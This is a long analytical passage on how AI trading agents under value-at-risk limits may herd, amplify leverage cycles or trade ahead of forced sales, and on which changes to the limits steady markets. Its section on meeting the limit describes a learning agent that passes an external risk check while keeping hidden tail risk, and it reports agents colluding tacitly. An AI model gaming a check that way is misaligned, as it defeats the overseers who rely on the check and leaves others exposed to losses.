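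The models resisted herding less when the prompt said that it was profitable. They then herded in 47% of decisions, though herding was the best choice in 82%. Hansen and Lee used this version to imitate the tuning that a financial firm would probably do, so firms' own agents may herd more than the untuned models. The models also depended on familiar cues. When red stood for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of what the signal implied. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Agents that shared a base model like Claude 3.5 would all have made the same mistake at once.

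Models are much more prone to follow others when they have no clear private signal. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts an experiment in which people chose songs to download after seeing how often others had downloaded them. In the adaptation, groups of language models made recommendations after seeing the group's current ones. Seeing these shifted the models' choices from their independent judgements about nine times as much as it shifted people's when the social cue was weak, and about four times as much when it was strong. Models without a reasoning step shifted two to three times as much as models with one. The multiples are rough because people and models were given different tasks. Still, the contrast with the trading game suggests that models are less likely to follow others when they can calculate an answer from a stated probability.

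Agents under VaR limits can sell together without herding. In Hansen and Lee's game, every trader has a private signal, and those who rely on it trade differently because the signals differ. But agents that estimate volatility by applying the same formula to the same prices all get the same signal to sell, and their trades match more closely the more faithfully each one follows its own calculation. Hansen and Lee mention this kind of coincidence, which economists call spurious herding, and leave the danger of everyone using similar models to other research.

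There is little evidence from live trading to settle how alike real fleets of agents are. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, covers simulations with up to 1,000 language-model investors that reproduce bubbles and the clustering of volatile days. It also lists standard tools for measuring how alike agents are, such as the correlation between their positions. None of the studies it reviews applies these tools to agents trading in a real market or records how agents from different firms move together.

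## Where does the prediction fail for agents that learn?

The prediction is weakest where an agent's own learned estimates decide how much it borrows. It holds best when a check outside the agent sets its leverage, because learning cannot change a sale that software carries out automatically. Agents that keep enough old data when they retrain could settle into the steady state in markets where memoryless banks would cycle. But agents may also learn to sell ahead of one another's forced sales, or to take risks that the limit does not measure. Nobody seems to have compared these effects by running learning agents under a value-at-risk limit estimated from prices that the agents move.

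### A check the agent cannot change

The bank models assume that traders cut their positions as soon as the limit tightens. Automatically closing positions that exceed the limit makes this true of an AI agent, whatever it has learned. The firm chose the formula, the memory ω and the reset time, and training the agent doesn't change them.

The agent can still learn how close to the limit to trade. Forced sales happen at bad prices, so an agent that has been through several might do better by staying further below the limit. If every agent in a fleet aims for 70% of the leverage the limit allows, leverage still moves in proportion to the limit, so the one-asset rule of Mazzarisi and colleagues still applies, with a k 30% lower. In the worked example with outside volatility of 0.5%, k falls from 1.22 to 0.85, and the market holds its steady state without any memory. In the calmest of the earlier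 examples, where k was 4.07, the memory required for a steady state falls from 0.61 to 0.48.

An agent will learn to keep this distance only if its training data contain forced sales, and data from calm years contain few. Its reward must also cover more than one step, because much of the cost of a forced sale is the profit the agent misses afterwards.

### Learning one's own price impact

An agent that trains on historical prices cannot learn its own price impact, because the recorded prices are the same whatever it does. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained agents this way on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The agents rewarded for steady returns learned to cut their holdings when the price had dropped from its seven-day high. If such agents held a large share of the market, their selling would deepen the drop, an effect they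 could not have learned in training.

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained agents in a market where trades move the price. To represent all other investors, they estimated demand for US stocks from the holdings that institutions reported between 1982 and 2021. Buying 1% of a company's shares in this market raises the price by about 2.7%. In each period, one, two or five agents divided their money between a single stock and cash. The agents learned by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of each choice, and their combined wealth was 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's market value. The researchers repeated this for ten stocks, with 50 simulations of each setting, and compared the agents with rational traders who know exactly how the market works.

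The agents did learn that large orders move prices. When a single agent's wealth rose from 1% to 10% of the stock's value, it cut the share of its money in the stock by 28 percentage points, while a rational trader would have cut it by 37.

Splitting the same 10% among five competing traders raises rational traders' stock holdings by 8 percentage points, because each trader considers only its own effect on the price. The same split raised the agents' holdings by 21 percentage points.

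The rational traders' 8 points matter more for leverage cycles than the agents' mistakes, because better learning would not remove them. Suppose leveraged traders hold 100 billion dollars of an asset, and one of them, an agent with 1 billion, makes a sale that lowers the price by 0.1%. The holders lose 100 million dollars in total, but the agent loses only about 1 million. A perfectly trained agent would therefore learn to give almost no weight to the losses it causes others. This is the second kind of myopia, except that the agent may predict the effect correctly and have no incentive to account for it.

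The next table compares the agents with the rational traders. The third column shows how much of a sudden, temporary increase in the supply of shares the traders absorb.

| Traders and their combined wealth | Return per period (agents / rational) | Supply shock absorbed (agents / rational) | Change in volatility (agents / rational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the stock's value | 3.7% / 4.6% | 0.5% / 2.9% | −0.6% / −1.0% |
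| One, 10% | 0.0% / 2.2% | 0.4% / 9.7% | −1.5% / −3.6% |
| Five, 10% | −1.8% / 1.2% | −0.5% / 15.1% | −3.1% / −4.6% |

The agents made prices slightly less volatile in every setting, which does not resemble a leverage cycle. They were much worse at absorbing a temporary increase in the supply of shares, and five agents with 10% of the wealth made the price fall a little further than it would have without them. Gufler and colleagues explain that a rational trader buys because they know the extra shares will soon disappear. The agents treat the lower price as a sign that other investors want the stock less, a change that lasts longer. A forced sale also adds supply for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, so agents like these would be poor buyers when a VaR limit made others sell. The supply of shares was constant during their training, so agents trained on forced sales might do better.

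Part of the agents' shortfall came from learning at the same time. When one agent tries random positions, it moves the price, and the others cannot tell this effect from that of their own trades. With five agents and 10% of the wealth, an agent trained alongside four rational traders later earned 2.8% more than one trained alongside four other learners. In another comparison, however, noise from the others' experiments accounted for only 1.0 percentage point of the shortfall, while the difficulty of finding the best response even to opponents that did not experiment accounted for 2.9 points.

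In an earlier experiment, an agent withdrew from a falling market with no limit forcing it to. Gufler (2024), in *The Rise of Algorithmic Trading*, gave one learning agent about a tenth of the money in a simulated US stock market. The agent reacted to prices more strongly than the average investor, so while it held the stock, the market absorbed orders up to 5% more easily than without it. When the price fell, the agent moved its money into bonds, and the market became about 3% worse at absorbing orders than without it. If γ in the worked example fell by 3%, the memory that the market needs would rise only from 0.10 to 0.11. The effect is small, but it comes when the price is falling, which is bad for anyone who has to sell.

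### When learning makes agents cautious

In another set of experiments, learning had the opposite effect on boldness. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let two agents trade an asset whose value they knew and other traders did not. Each agent chose among 15 order sizes and learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each choice in each situation. In the simplest version, an agent updates an entry by taking a weighted average of the old entry and the profit it has just made. The weight on the new profit is called the learning rate (Colliard and colleagues, 2025), and it plays the same role as 1 − ω in a volatility estimate. Dou and colleagues set it at 0.01, which corresponds to a memory of 0.99 per update.

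Across 1,000 simulations of each setting, the agents traded less on what they knew, without communicating, and so earned more than traders who compete would. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

The agents reached this outcome in two ways. When random trading by others was light, each agent learned to trade aggressively after the price had strayed from its usual pattern, which punished a rival that had stopped cooperating. When random trading was heavy, this threat could not work, and the agents became cautious through a learning error. Suppose a bold order earns 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and a cautious order earns 8 almost every time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the recorded value of the bold order varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it will eventually fall below 8. The agent then switches to the cautious order and stops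 updating the bold order's value, so it never learns that the low value was due to bad luck. Dou and colleagues found that this error grows with the learning rate.

Agents with this error might borrow less than a VaR limit allows. That would steady the market but leave it less liquid for traders who have to sell. In contrast, the agents of Gufler and colleagues became too bold when there were more of them. The two experiments use different algorithms, and Gufler and colleagues ruled out collusion by hiding past trades from their agents. So neither caution nor boldness can be taken as typical of agents that learn.

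Both experiments needed a simulator. In the Q-learning experiment, random exploration alone makes each agent try every order size about 1.3 million times, or 20 million trades in all. At one trade a minute during US market hours, that would take about 200 years.

Such a simulator has to assume how prices respond to trades, and a wrong assumption can mislead the agent. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, trained an agent to buy a fixed quantity by a deadline. Strategies optimized under the usual assumption, that an order of a given size always moves the price by the same amount, performed poorly once the market makers (the traders who quote prices) were also learning. When the market makers had an information advantage, they exploited the agent's predictable orders. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, sees the same problem with testing algorithms one at a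 time, since each one's environment includes the others.

### Could agents learn the steady state?

Like the banks, agents that retrain on recent data can mistakenly expect last period's volatility to continue after their own leverage has changed. Machine-learning researchers have worked out when this mistake corrects itself.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions change the data they predict. A traffic app that sends everyone down the quiet road is an everyday example. Its operator retrains the model on the new data, the new model changes the data again, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if

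$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{c} < 1.$$

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters shift by one unit. β is the most that the slope of the prediction error can change per unit, and c is the least curvature the error has. If the condition fails, repeated retraining may never settle. If it does settle, the model is correct about the data it creates, as a volatility estimate is at the steady state, but the outcome may not be the best available.

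To apply this condition to the leverage rule, suppose the agents' borrowing depends on a learned volatility forecast, trained to minimize squared errors in the variance. For that kind of error, β and c are equal, so only ε matters. A forecast that is 1% too low makes agents borrow 1% too much, which raises actual volatility by k%, so ε equals k. Agents that retrain only on data from the latest period therefore reach the steady state if k is below 1, which is the same condition as for banks with no memory. These calculations extend the one-asset rule to retraining, and they hold for small deviations from the steady state when all agents retrain together.

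Training on older data helps the steady state hold. If agents retrain on the last n periods with equal weights, and leverage was different in each period, the steady state holds as long as k is below n. The following schedules show that the number of different leverage settings in the data matters, not the length of the record.

| How often agents retrain | Data they use | Leverage settings in the data | Steady state holds if k is below |
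|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Last month | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly | Last 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| Yearly | Last 12 months | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly | Last 5 years | 5 | 5 |

A firm that trains its agents on a year of data makes the market less steady if it retrains them once a year instead of once a month. With yearly retraining, all the data comes from one leverage setting, so the agents overreact to it, as a bank with no memory does. An agent that reads current volatility and adjusts its borrowing between retrainings would also follow the faster rule.

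Agents that give all past data equal weight eventually reach the steady state at any k, because the newest period makes up a shrinking share of the data. Suppose that in the calmest market from the earlier examples, where k is 4.07, the first estimate leaves leverage 1% too high. After the next observation leverage is 1.5% too low, then 1.1% too high, then 0.3% too low, and after that almost exactly right. Economists who study adaptive learning, in which people forecast by updating statistical estimates, call such a steady state learnable.

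But agents that weight all past data equally adapt very slowly when the news itself changes. Suppose an agent has ten years of monthly data and the market's volatility doubles. After a year, its estimate has risen by only 13%, and the agent is borrowing almost 1.8 times as much as it should. Agents therefore have a good reason to discount old data, but economists have found that discounting can destabilize a market even without a VaR limit.

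Branch and Evans (2011), in *Learning about Risk and Return*, study investors who estimate both the expected price of a share and its risk from past prices. In a follow-up, Branch and Evans write the price as

$$p_t = \beta\,E_t(p_{t+1}+y_{t+1}) - \beta\,a\,\sigma_t^2\,z_t,$$

where β is now a discount factor, y the dividend, a the investors' aversion to risk, σ² their estimate of the variance and z the supply of shares. The last term is a discount for risk. With β at 0.95, a rise in estimated risk that deepens the discount by 0.10 per period lowers the price by about 0.10 if investors expect it to pass at once. If they come to expect lower prices for good, the same rise lowers the price by 1.90.

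In the simulation in *Learning about Risk and Return*, the price stays between 7.3 and 10.1 about 95% of the time when investors have correct expectations. When investors learn instead, the price often leaves that range in repeated bubbles and crashes. According to the abstract, how often this happens depends on how quickly investors discount past data, and changes in their estimates of risk play a central part. *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (2016) finds price cycles in a model where investors use discounted data to estimate how fast prices grow. These investors hold less when risk seems higher because they dislike risk. Replacing a VaR limit with an agent's own learned caution would therefore not guarantee a steady market.

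### What a steady market cannot teach

A better agent would learn how volatility depends on the fleet's leverage and choose the steady level directly, as the traders in the correct-expectations models do. But in a steady market the fleet's leverage hardly changes, so its effect on volatility is nearly impossible to estimate.

In the worked example, 1% more leverage raises volatility by 1.22%. If news makes volatility vary by about 20% from month to month while leverage varies by 1%, an agent would need about 1,075 months (90 years) of data to estimate this effect with a standard error half its size. If leverage varied by 10%, eleven months would be enough.

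Simple estimates of how leverage affects volatility would also be misleading. A VaR limit keeps leverage low after volatility rises, and high volatility tends to last, so the two appear together in the data. An agent that treated this correlation as causal would conclude that borrowing more makes markets calmer.

An agent could experiment by changing its own leverage, but if it holds a thousandth of the leveraged assets, raising its leverage by 20% would raise the fleet's by only 0.02%. The experiment would work only if many agents changed their leverage together.

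When a market swings, its data contain evidence about what causes the swings. Agents that learn from this evidence could stop the swings, but if they discount old data, they would gradually lose the evidence and the cycle could return. This possibility follows from the arithmetic of discounting, but no experiment has tested it in a market with VaR limits.

Gufler and colleagues point out a related problem for agents that train entirely on past data. Firms have already been trading with earlier models, so the data reflects what those models did. An agent trained on years when few programs used VaR limits would learn the price impact of far fewer such programs than it would be trading alongside.

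### Selling ahead of a forced sale

None of the bank models that produce cycles includes a trader who anticipates a forced sale. Yet VaR limits make forced sales unusually easy to predict, because the price history is public and the usual formulas are well known. If daily volatility was 1% and a market falls 5% today, anyone can work out that traders with an ω of 0.94 must cut their positions by 36%. A trader who knows this can buy from them at a low price, or sell before they do.

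Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) explain in *Predatory Trading* why the second choice can be profitable. When a large trader has to sell, others sell at the same time and buy back afterwards. Suppose a fund must sell 50 units of an asset priced at 100, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.10. If the fund sells alone, the price falls to 95 and it gets 97.50 per unit on average. If another trader sells 30 units alongside it, the price falls to 92 and both get 96 on average. The other trader then buys back its 30 units at an average of 93.50 as the price recovers to 95. It earns 75, the same amount the fund loses compared with selling alone.

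The price ends at 95 in both cases, but VaR limits respond to the path it took. Suppose the rest of a fleet has a 99% limit, an ω of 0.94 and an estimated daily volatility of 1%. A one-day fall of 5% cuts its target leverage from 43 to 27, while a fall of 8% cuts it to 20. The predator's temporary selling therefore forces sales that the first sale alone would not have caused. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that a trader can profit from pushing another into trouble, and that the crisis can spread from trader to trader.

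In their model, predation is most severe when the market is illiquid and there are few predators. Many competing agents should therefore be less dangerous than one, since they would bid against each other to buy back the asset. But two agents that had learned not to trade aggressively against each other, like those of Dou and colleagues, might not compete away the profit.

Agents that foresee a forced sale can steady the price by buying, but only if they can do so without exceeding their own limits. These buyers would therefore have to be unleveraged investors, or agents that had stayed some distance below their limits.

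Agents that plan ahead might even help create the boom. Goldstein describes a second experiment by the three economists, in which agents learned to plan several steps ahead. They bought aggressively together, which produced a bubble, and then sold together, which produced a sharp reversal. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds that the market also contained arbitrageurs with limited means and positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The planning agents coordinated without communication or shared intent.

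Traders under a VaR limit are, in a sense, positive-feedback investors. Agents that plan ahead could, in principle, buy slowly enough to keep estimated volatility low, wait for the limits to loosen, and then sell to the traders under those limits. The experiment does not include VaR limits, so we don't know how well this would work. The strategy would fail against a fleet that was already borrowing as much as it could, unless the slow price rise lowered the fleet's volatility estimates further.

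### Meeting the limit and keeping the risk

The discussion so far has assumed that the limit measures the agent's risk correctly, apart from the feedback. But a trader can satisfy the limit and still risk large losses, because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models a manager who maximizes the expected utility of wealth under a VaR limit. The manager insures against moderate losses, which would otherwise break the limit, but leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, because their total probability is small enough for the limit to permit them. To pay for this insurance, the manager accepts less wealth in the worst outcomes than a manager with no limit would. When such managers make up a large part of the market, prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones.

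Danielsson's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002) shows that a bank can lower its reported VaR with put options, which pay when a price falls below a set level. Suppose a portfolio has a daily 99% VaR of 10 and normally distributed returns. The trader buys a put that covers all losses beyond 5, and pays for it by selling puts that cover losses beyond 10. At fair prices, the trader has to sell 18 of them.

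| Loss on the original portfolio | Loss with the options |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 41 |
| 15 | 95 |

VaR has fallen by half, so the same equity now supports a position twice as large. The original portfolio loses more than 12 on about one day in 390. In practice, buyers pay more than the fair price for protection against extreme losses, so the trader would sell fewer puts and the worst losses would be smaller, though still far larger than before.

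A bank's managers would have to do this deliberately, knowing why, but a learning agent could arrive at it by trial and error. If its reward is profit and an external check rejects any portfolio whose VaR is too high, it will try positions until it finds profitable ones that pass. Selling protection against rare losses is a good candidate. About half of all one-year records contain no one-in-390 day of this kind, and an agent trained on one of those would see only the income from the puts. It would behave like Basak and Shapiro's manager without having weighed the worst outcomes.

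An agent can take more risk than the limit is meant to allow without using options, because the volatility estimate is uncertain. Suppose 100 unrelated assets all have true daily volatility of 1%, and the limit uses a moving average with an ω of 0.94. The estimates will differ by chance, and the lowest will typically be about 30% too low. An agent that looks for the most leverage will choose that asset and borrow over 40% more than the asset's true volatility would allow. If the other agents use the same formula and prices, they will choose the same asset.

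A limit that underestimates risk would force fewer sales in calm periods, which would work against the prediction, but it would make the eventual sales larger. Halving the reported risk of a given position doubles k, so it destabilizes the market as much as halving the market's liquidity would.

### The missing experiment

Basak and Shapiro's result is a theorem about an ideal manager, and Danielsson's is an example. Experiments could test whether learning agents would discover these strategies, but the learning traders in the experiments above have no VaR limit to get around. The table also includes *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), in which agents learn to quote prices in competition with one another.

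| Experiment | Do the agents' trades move the price? | What restricts their positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gufler and colleagues | Yes | No borrowing and no short selling |
| Gufler | Yes | No borrowing and no short selling |
| Dou and colleagues | Yes | A fixed range of order sizes |
| Cheridito and colleagues | Yes | A fixed quantity to buy by a deadline |
| Aldridge and colleagues | No | Holdings between zero and fully invested |
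| Wang and colleagues | No | Fixed caps on inventory |

Aldridge and colleagues come closest to a limit based on recent prices, because they divide the agent's reward by volatility over the previous 24 hours. This makes a gain in a calm hour count for more than an equal gain in a volatile one, but it does not cap the agent's holdings. Their agents cannot borrow or affect prices, so the feedback loop between volatility and leverage never starts.

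In the experiments where trades move prices, the agents have no debt, so they never face a forced sale and learn about price impact only from trades they choose to make. The missing test could use the market of Gufler and colleagues, where agents that held 10% of a stock would lower its price by about a quarter if they sold everything. If news moved the price by 15% per period, a 95% limit would give a k of about 1, where the steady state begins to depend on memory. The test would let the agents borrow under a limit based on the simulated prices, and vary ω and the retraining schedule. It would show whether they learn to hold back, overshoot like the banks, or try to sell before one another.

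## Which changes to the limits steady the market, and at what cost?

The best-supported change is to make limits respond less to recent volatility once the traders under them are large enough to move prices. A fixed cap on leverage does this in calm markets, when cycles are most likely, and reduces borrowing only modestly. Estimating volatility from a longer history and adjusting to it more slowly also prevent cycles, but they leave traders exposed for longer when risk really has risen. Nearly all the evidence comes from models whose traders follow fixed rules and from measurements of clearing houses' margin.

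### Longer memory and who pays for it

Under the one-asset rule of Mazzarisi and colleagues, a longer memory always steadies the market, but it also makes traders slower to react to changes in risk. If outside events double daily volatility from 1% to 2%, and traders update a 99% value-at-risk limit every day, their volatility estimates are still too low twenty trading days later.

| Daily memory ω | Estimated volatility | Share of days with losses beyond the limit |
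|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 1.77% | 2.0% |
| 0.98 | 1.41% | 5.0% |
| 0.995 | 1.13% | 9.4% |

Losses should exceed the limit on only 1% of days. Traders with a memory of 0.995 have cut their leverage by 12% when they should have halved it.

A single trader that lengthens its memory bears this drawback in full and hardly changes the market. In a market with a k of 1.5 where everyone has a memory of 0.1 per reset, the stability sum for mixed memories is 1.23, and the steady state needs a sum of 1 or less. If a trader with 1% of the leveraged assets raises its memory to 0.9, the sum falls only to 1.22, and the market keeps cycling. Traders with about a fifth of the leveraged assets would have to do the same to restore the steady state. Each of them would then do better by going back to a short memory, as long as the others did not.

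Mazzarisi and colleagues conclude that a longer memory can seem pointless for one firm yet be worthwhile when every firm adopts it, so they favor a common policy. By the calculation above, a rule could exempt most of the market and still work. The exempt traders would then benefit from the steadier market while keeping their quicker reactions, which gives the others a good reason to object.

### Moving to the new limit more slowly

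Traders can also move to a new target more slowly. In the model of Aymanns and colleagues that produces a slow boom and a crash, the bank normally closes 95% of the gap between its actual and target balance sheet in each step of about five weeks. When they lowered this speed, the market stayed steady at much higher leverage and with a much larger bank. When they let the bank raise its leverage quickly but cut it slowly, slower cuts made the market steadier.

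Adding an adjustment speed to the one-asset rule helps explain this. If memoryless traders close a fraction θ of the gap at each reset, a small deviation in leverage is multiplied each time by 1 − θ(1 + k). The steady state is therefore stable as long as k is below 2/θ − 1. The table applies this condition with γ = 100.

| Share of the gap closed at each reset | Highest leverage at which the steady state holds | Price effect of news at that leverage |
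|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 2 times the effect of news alone |
| Half | 76 | 4 times |
| A tenth | 96 | 20 times |

Slower adjustment removes the swings but not the amplification. Traders who close a tenth of the gap to their target leverage at a time can hold steady at a leverage of 96, where a small piece of bad news would ruin them. So slow adjustment also needs a cap on leverage.

Adjusting leverage gradually also requires permission to exceed the limit for a while. Suppose a trader has leverage of 43 when its volatility estimate doubles, which cuts its target to 21. If it closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day, its leverage is still 34 after five trading days. Some software closes excess positions at once, so the operator of an AI agent would have to program the delay.

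This advice is compatible with the finding of Mazzarisi and colleagues that swings shrink when traders rebalance more often, because the two results concern different trades. Frequent rebalancing keeps leverage at the current target and gives traders a more precise volatility estimate. The speed that Aymanns and colleagues vary is mostly how fast traders move to a new target. A trader could rebalance often and still move slowly to a new target.

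### How strongly should leverage respond to volatility?

Aymanns and colleagues compare a whole family of limits, in which target leverage is

$$\lambda = c\,(\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2)^{\,b}.$$

The constant c sets how much leverage the limit allows overall, and σ₀ stops leverage from becoming infinite when estimated volatility is zero. The exponent b determines how leverage responds to volatility. When b is −0.5, the formula is the usual VaR limit; when b is 0, leverage is constant; and when b is positive, leverage rises with volatility.

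To make the comparison fair, they held the bank's average leverage at 5.8 and adjusted the other settings to match. They simulated 500 years of trading for each exponent and looked for the one with the smallest realized shortfall, the average of the bank's worst trading losses relative to its equity.

| Bank's size relative to the fund | Outside volatility | Best exponent | Change in leverage when volatility doubles |
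|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Strongly clustered | −0.5 | Falls by half |
| 0.1 | Less clustered | About −0.2 | Falls by a quarter |
| 0.27 | Less clustered | About 0 | None |

The paper's text gives the middle value as 0.2, but this is a misprint, since the figure caption gives −0.2 and the text describes the policy as still procyclical.

The full VaR response protects a tiny bank and harms nobody. As the bank grows, its own trades cause more of the volatility, and cutting leverage in response adds to it. Only the bank's size differs between the last two rows, so they isolate this effect. The first two rows also differ in the pattern of outside volatility, so size may not explain the whole move from −0.5 to −0.2. The test covers only one level of average leverage.

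The relevant size is that of all traders under similar limits combined, so a small fleet of AI agents in a market full of banks with the same VaR rule would belong in the lower rows of the table.

A limit that rises with volatility can also destabilize the market. It could help in a crash by letting traders borrow more and buy as prices fall, but estimated volatility also rises after a sharp rally. Traders can then borrow more to keep buying, which drives prices and volatility higher still. In the simulations without shocks, raising leverage under these limits mostly took the market from a steady state to runaway prices, with only a narrow range of cycles in between.

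Aymanns and Farmer had been more favourable to such limits a year earlier, reporting that the ceiling at which the market becomes unstable rises steadily with the exponent. Their result differs because they compared exponents at the same value of c, which gives different leverage at each exponent. With c at 0.5 and volatility at 10%, the formula gives leverage of 5 when b is −0.5, but only 0.5 when b is 0 and 0.05 when b is 0.5. So a limit that rises with volatility needs a far larger c to reach the same leverage. Aymanns and colleagues later measured the ceiling in leverage instead, and without shocks it was the same for every exponent. The earlier paper also set σ₀ to zero for this test, so target leverage under a rising limit falls to zero as the market calms, and the market is bound to be steady because the bank has almost nothing to sell.

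Aymanns and Farmer also tested a rule under which a regulator loosens the VaR limit after prices fall and tightens it after they rise, to avoid treating a rally and a crash alike. With well-chosen settings, the rule reduced the relative variation in prices about tenfold, but most of this gain disappeared when the regulator reacted too strongly. In a simulation with random shocks, the rule also replaced some of the large, slow swings with small, rapid ones.

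### Caps, floors and stressed periods

Under a VaR limit, setting a minimum volatility estimate is equivalent to capping leverage. If a trader with a 99% limit can't use an estimate below 2% a day, its leverage can't exceed 21.5. Aymanns and Farmer found that a low enough cap keeps the price almost constant, but a cap above the bank's normal range of leverage has no effect.

Under the one-asset rule, for example, leverage in the earlier market with outside volatility of 0.5% and a memory of 0.05 alternates between 73 and 35. A cap of 60 narrows the swing to between 60 and 50. A cap of 50, just below the steady-state leverage of 55, stops the cycle. Average leverage over the original cycle was 54, so this cap reduces average borrowing by only about 7%.

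A cap also binds at a good time, when news is calm and traders would otherwise borrow most, which is when the steady state is hardest to keep. If news becomes twice as volatile, the steady-state leverage falls to 38, so the VaR limit binds instead of the cap, and traders have to cut leverage by about a quarter from the cap of 50. Without a cap, they would have had leverage of 81 in the calmest market in the earlier examples, and would have to cut it by more than half.

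The right cap is hard to choose because it depends on market liquidity, which changes and is difficult to measure. Basel III, the set of bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, includes a cap of this kind called the leverage ratio, which requires core capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures and so limits leverage to about 33. That cap would bind in the market just described, but steady-state leverage in the earlier thin market was 21, so swings there could grow for some time before they reached it. Even a binding cap does not remove amplification. In simulations by Thurner and colleagues, funds crashed the market when they hit a fixed ceiling.

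The Basel Committee's market-risk rules change the estimate instead. After the crisis, the committee added a charge for stressed VaR, which banks calculate from a 12-month period of severe market stress. Its later rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, also calibrated to a stressed period. Since that period usually stays the same during a boom, the capital required for a given holding falls little when markets are calm. In the terms of Aymanns and colleagues, this moves the exponent towards zero. The drawback is that banks must back the same holding with more equity in every ordinary year. Like the older capital charge, the rules do not apply to hedge funds.

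### What the remedies cost at clearing houses

Clearing houses have used similar remedies on initial margin for years, with mixed success. *Procyclicality in Central Counterparty Margin Models* (Odabasioglu, 2023) reports that margin models around the world reacted severely when volatility rose, even though these tools were widely used.

Murphy and Vause (2021), in *A CBA of APC*, measured what each tool achieves and costs. They calculated the margin on a dollar–yen futures contract from daily exchange rates between 1984 and 2020, using a one-day 99.5% VaR model with a memory of 0.98. Margin averaged 2.6% of the contract's value but exceeded three times that on 43 of 8,874 days. They also measured the largest increases within 20 business days, which traders have to fund at short notice, and the ratio of the highest margin to the lowest. If that ratio is 2, a trader who has built the largest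 position they can afford at the lowest margin may have to sell half of it when margin peaks.

| Change to the model | Largest increases in a month | Highest margin relative to lowest | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of 0.995 | Reduced more than by the floor, buffer or stressed weight | Reduced, slightly less than by some other tools | Slightly higher |
| Floor based on 10 years of data | Reduced a little | Reduced clearly | Up by about 0.3% of contract value |
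| Buffer of 25%, released under stress | Reduced a little | Reduced by less than 25% | Up by almost 25% |
| 25% weight on a stressed period | Reduced noticeably | Reduced clearly | Clearly higher |
| Cap on margin | Reduced | Reduced | Slightly lower |

The cap in the last row works in the opposite direction to a cap on leverage. It stops margin from rising in a crisis, so traders can keep their positions, but losses beyond the margin may fall on a fund that all the clearing house's members pay into.

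Longer memory looks like the best trade-off for this contract, although the test that Murphy and Vause used to screen their models makes it look better than it should. The test counts how often losses exceeded the margin over the whole period but ignores whether those days came close together. As the table of lagging estimates shows, a model with a long memory can have too many such days in a crisis and still pass because the quiet years offset them. The ranking also changes with the portfolio. For a mix of three currencies, the floor no longer reduced the largest increases, and the buffer made them bigger.

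Murphy and Vause measured margin but did not model how the resulting trades would affect prices. Smaller margin calls should mean fewer forced sales, though how much steadier that would make the market is an open question.

The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* (2025) describes rules that require a British clearing house to use at least one of the three tools in the middle of the table: the floor, the buffer or the stressed weight. A clearing house could therefore choose the buffer, which did worst for its cost in the study by Murphy and Vause. The statement describes a "trilemma" between covering losses, keeping average margin low and keeping margin from reacting too much. Each clearing house must set a tolerance for increases in margin, but an increase beyond it leads to a review and is not capped.

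International reforms have so far concentrated on making margin calls easier to predict. The Basel Committee (BCBS), CPMI, which covers payment and clearing systems, and IOSCO, which represents securities regulators, began with a joint review in 2022. Their *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) makes ten final proposals on transparency, governance and the review of margin models. BCBS and IOSCO's *Streamlining variation margin processes and initial margin responsiveness of margin models* (2025) covers derivatives that do not go through a clearing house. Traders who can foresee a margin call can raise cash in advance, but others who foresee it can sell ahead of anyone who has not raised it.

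### Counting the effect of one's own sales

The limits discussed so far value a holding at the last market price, which nobody could get for the whole of a large position. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, would value it at the average price the owner could expect from selling all of it at an orderly pace. They start from the empirical rule that price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold:

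$$I = Y\sigma\sqrt{Q/V}.$$

Here Q is the number of shares sold, V the daily trading volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant of about 1. The sale lowers the price of the last share by I and the average price by two thirds of I.

Suppose a trader has assets of 100 and debt of 88.9, so its leverage is 9, and selling everything would push the price down by 10%. The sale would bring in 93.3 and leave equity of 4.4 instead of 11.1. Leverage calculated from the sale proceeds is 21. If the sale would push the price down by more than 16.7%, the proceeds would not cover the debt. In general, a trader cannot expect to sell everything without going bankrupt when its leverage multiplied by the fraction by which the sale would lower the price exceeds 1.5.

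Small sales move the price disproportionately under a square-root rule, so selling at first raises leverage at market prices. In this example, selling the first 1% of the position raises leverage from 9 to 9.7, and the trader has to sell about half of the position before leverage falls below 9 again. A trader who tries to meet a tighter limit with a small sale therefore ends up further above it. Traders can see this problem before they buy if they value the position at what a sale would bring in. Caccioli and colleagues find little danger in very liquid shares, but trouble at surprisingly low leverage in credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default.

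Their method could create a feedback loop of its own, because a jump in σ or a drop in V would lower the value of every holding and force sales. They therefore advise estimating both over a long window, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week or so.

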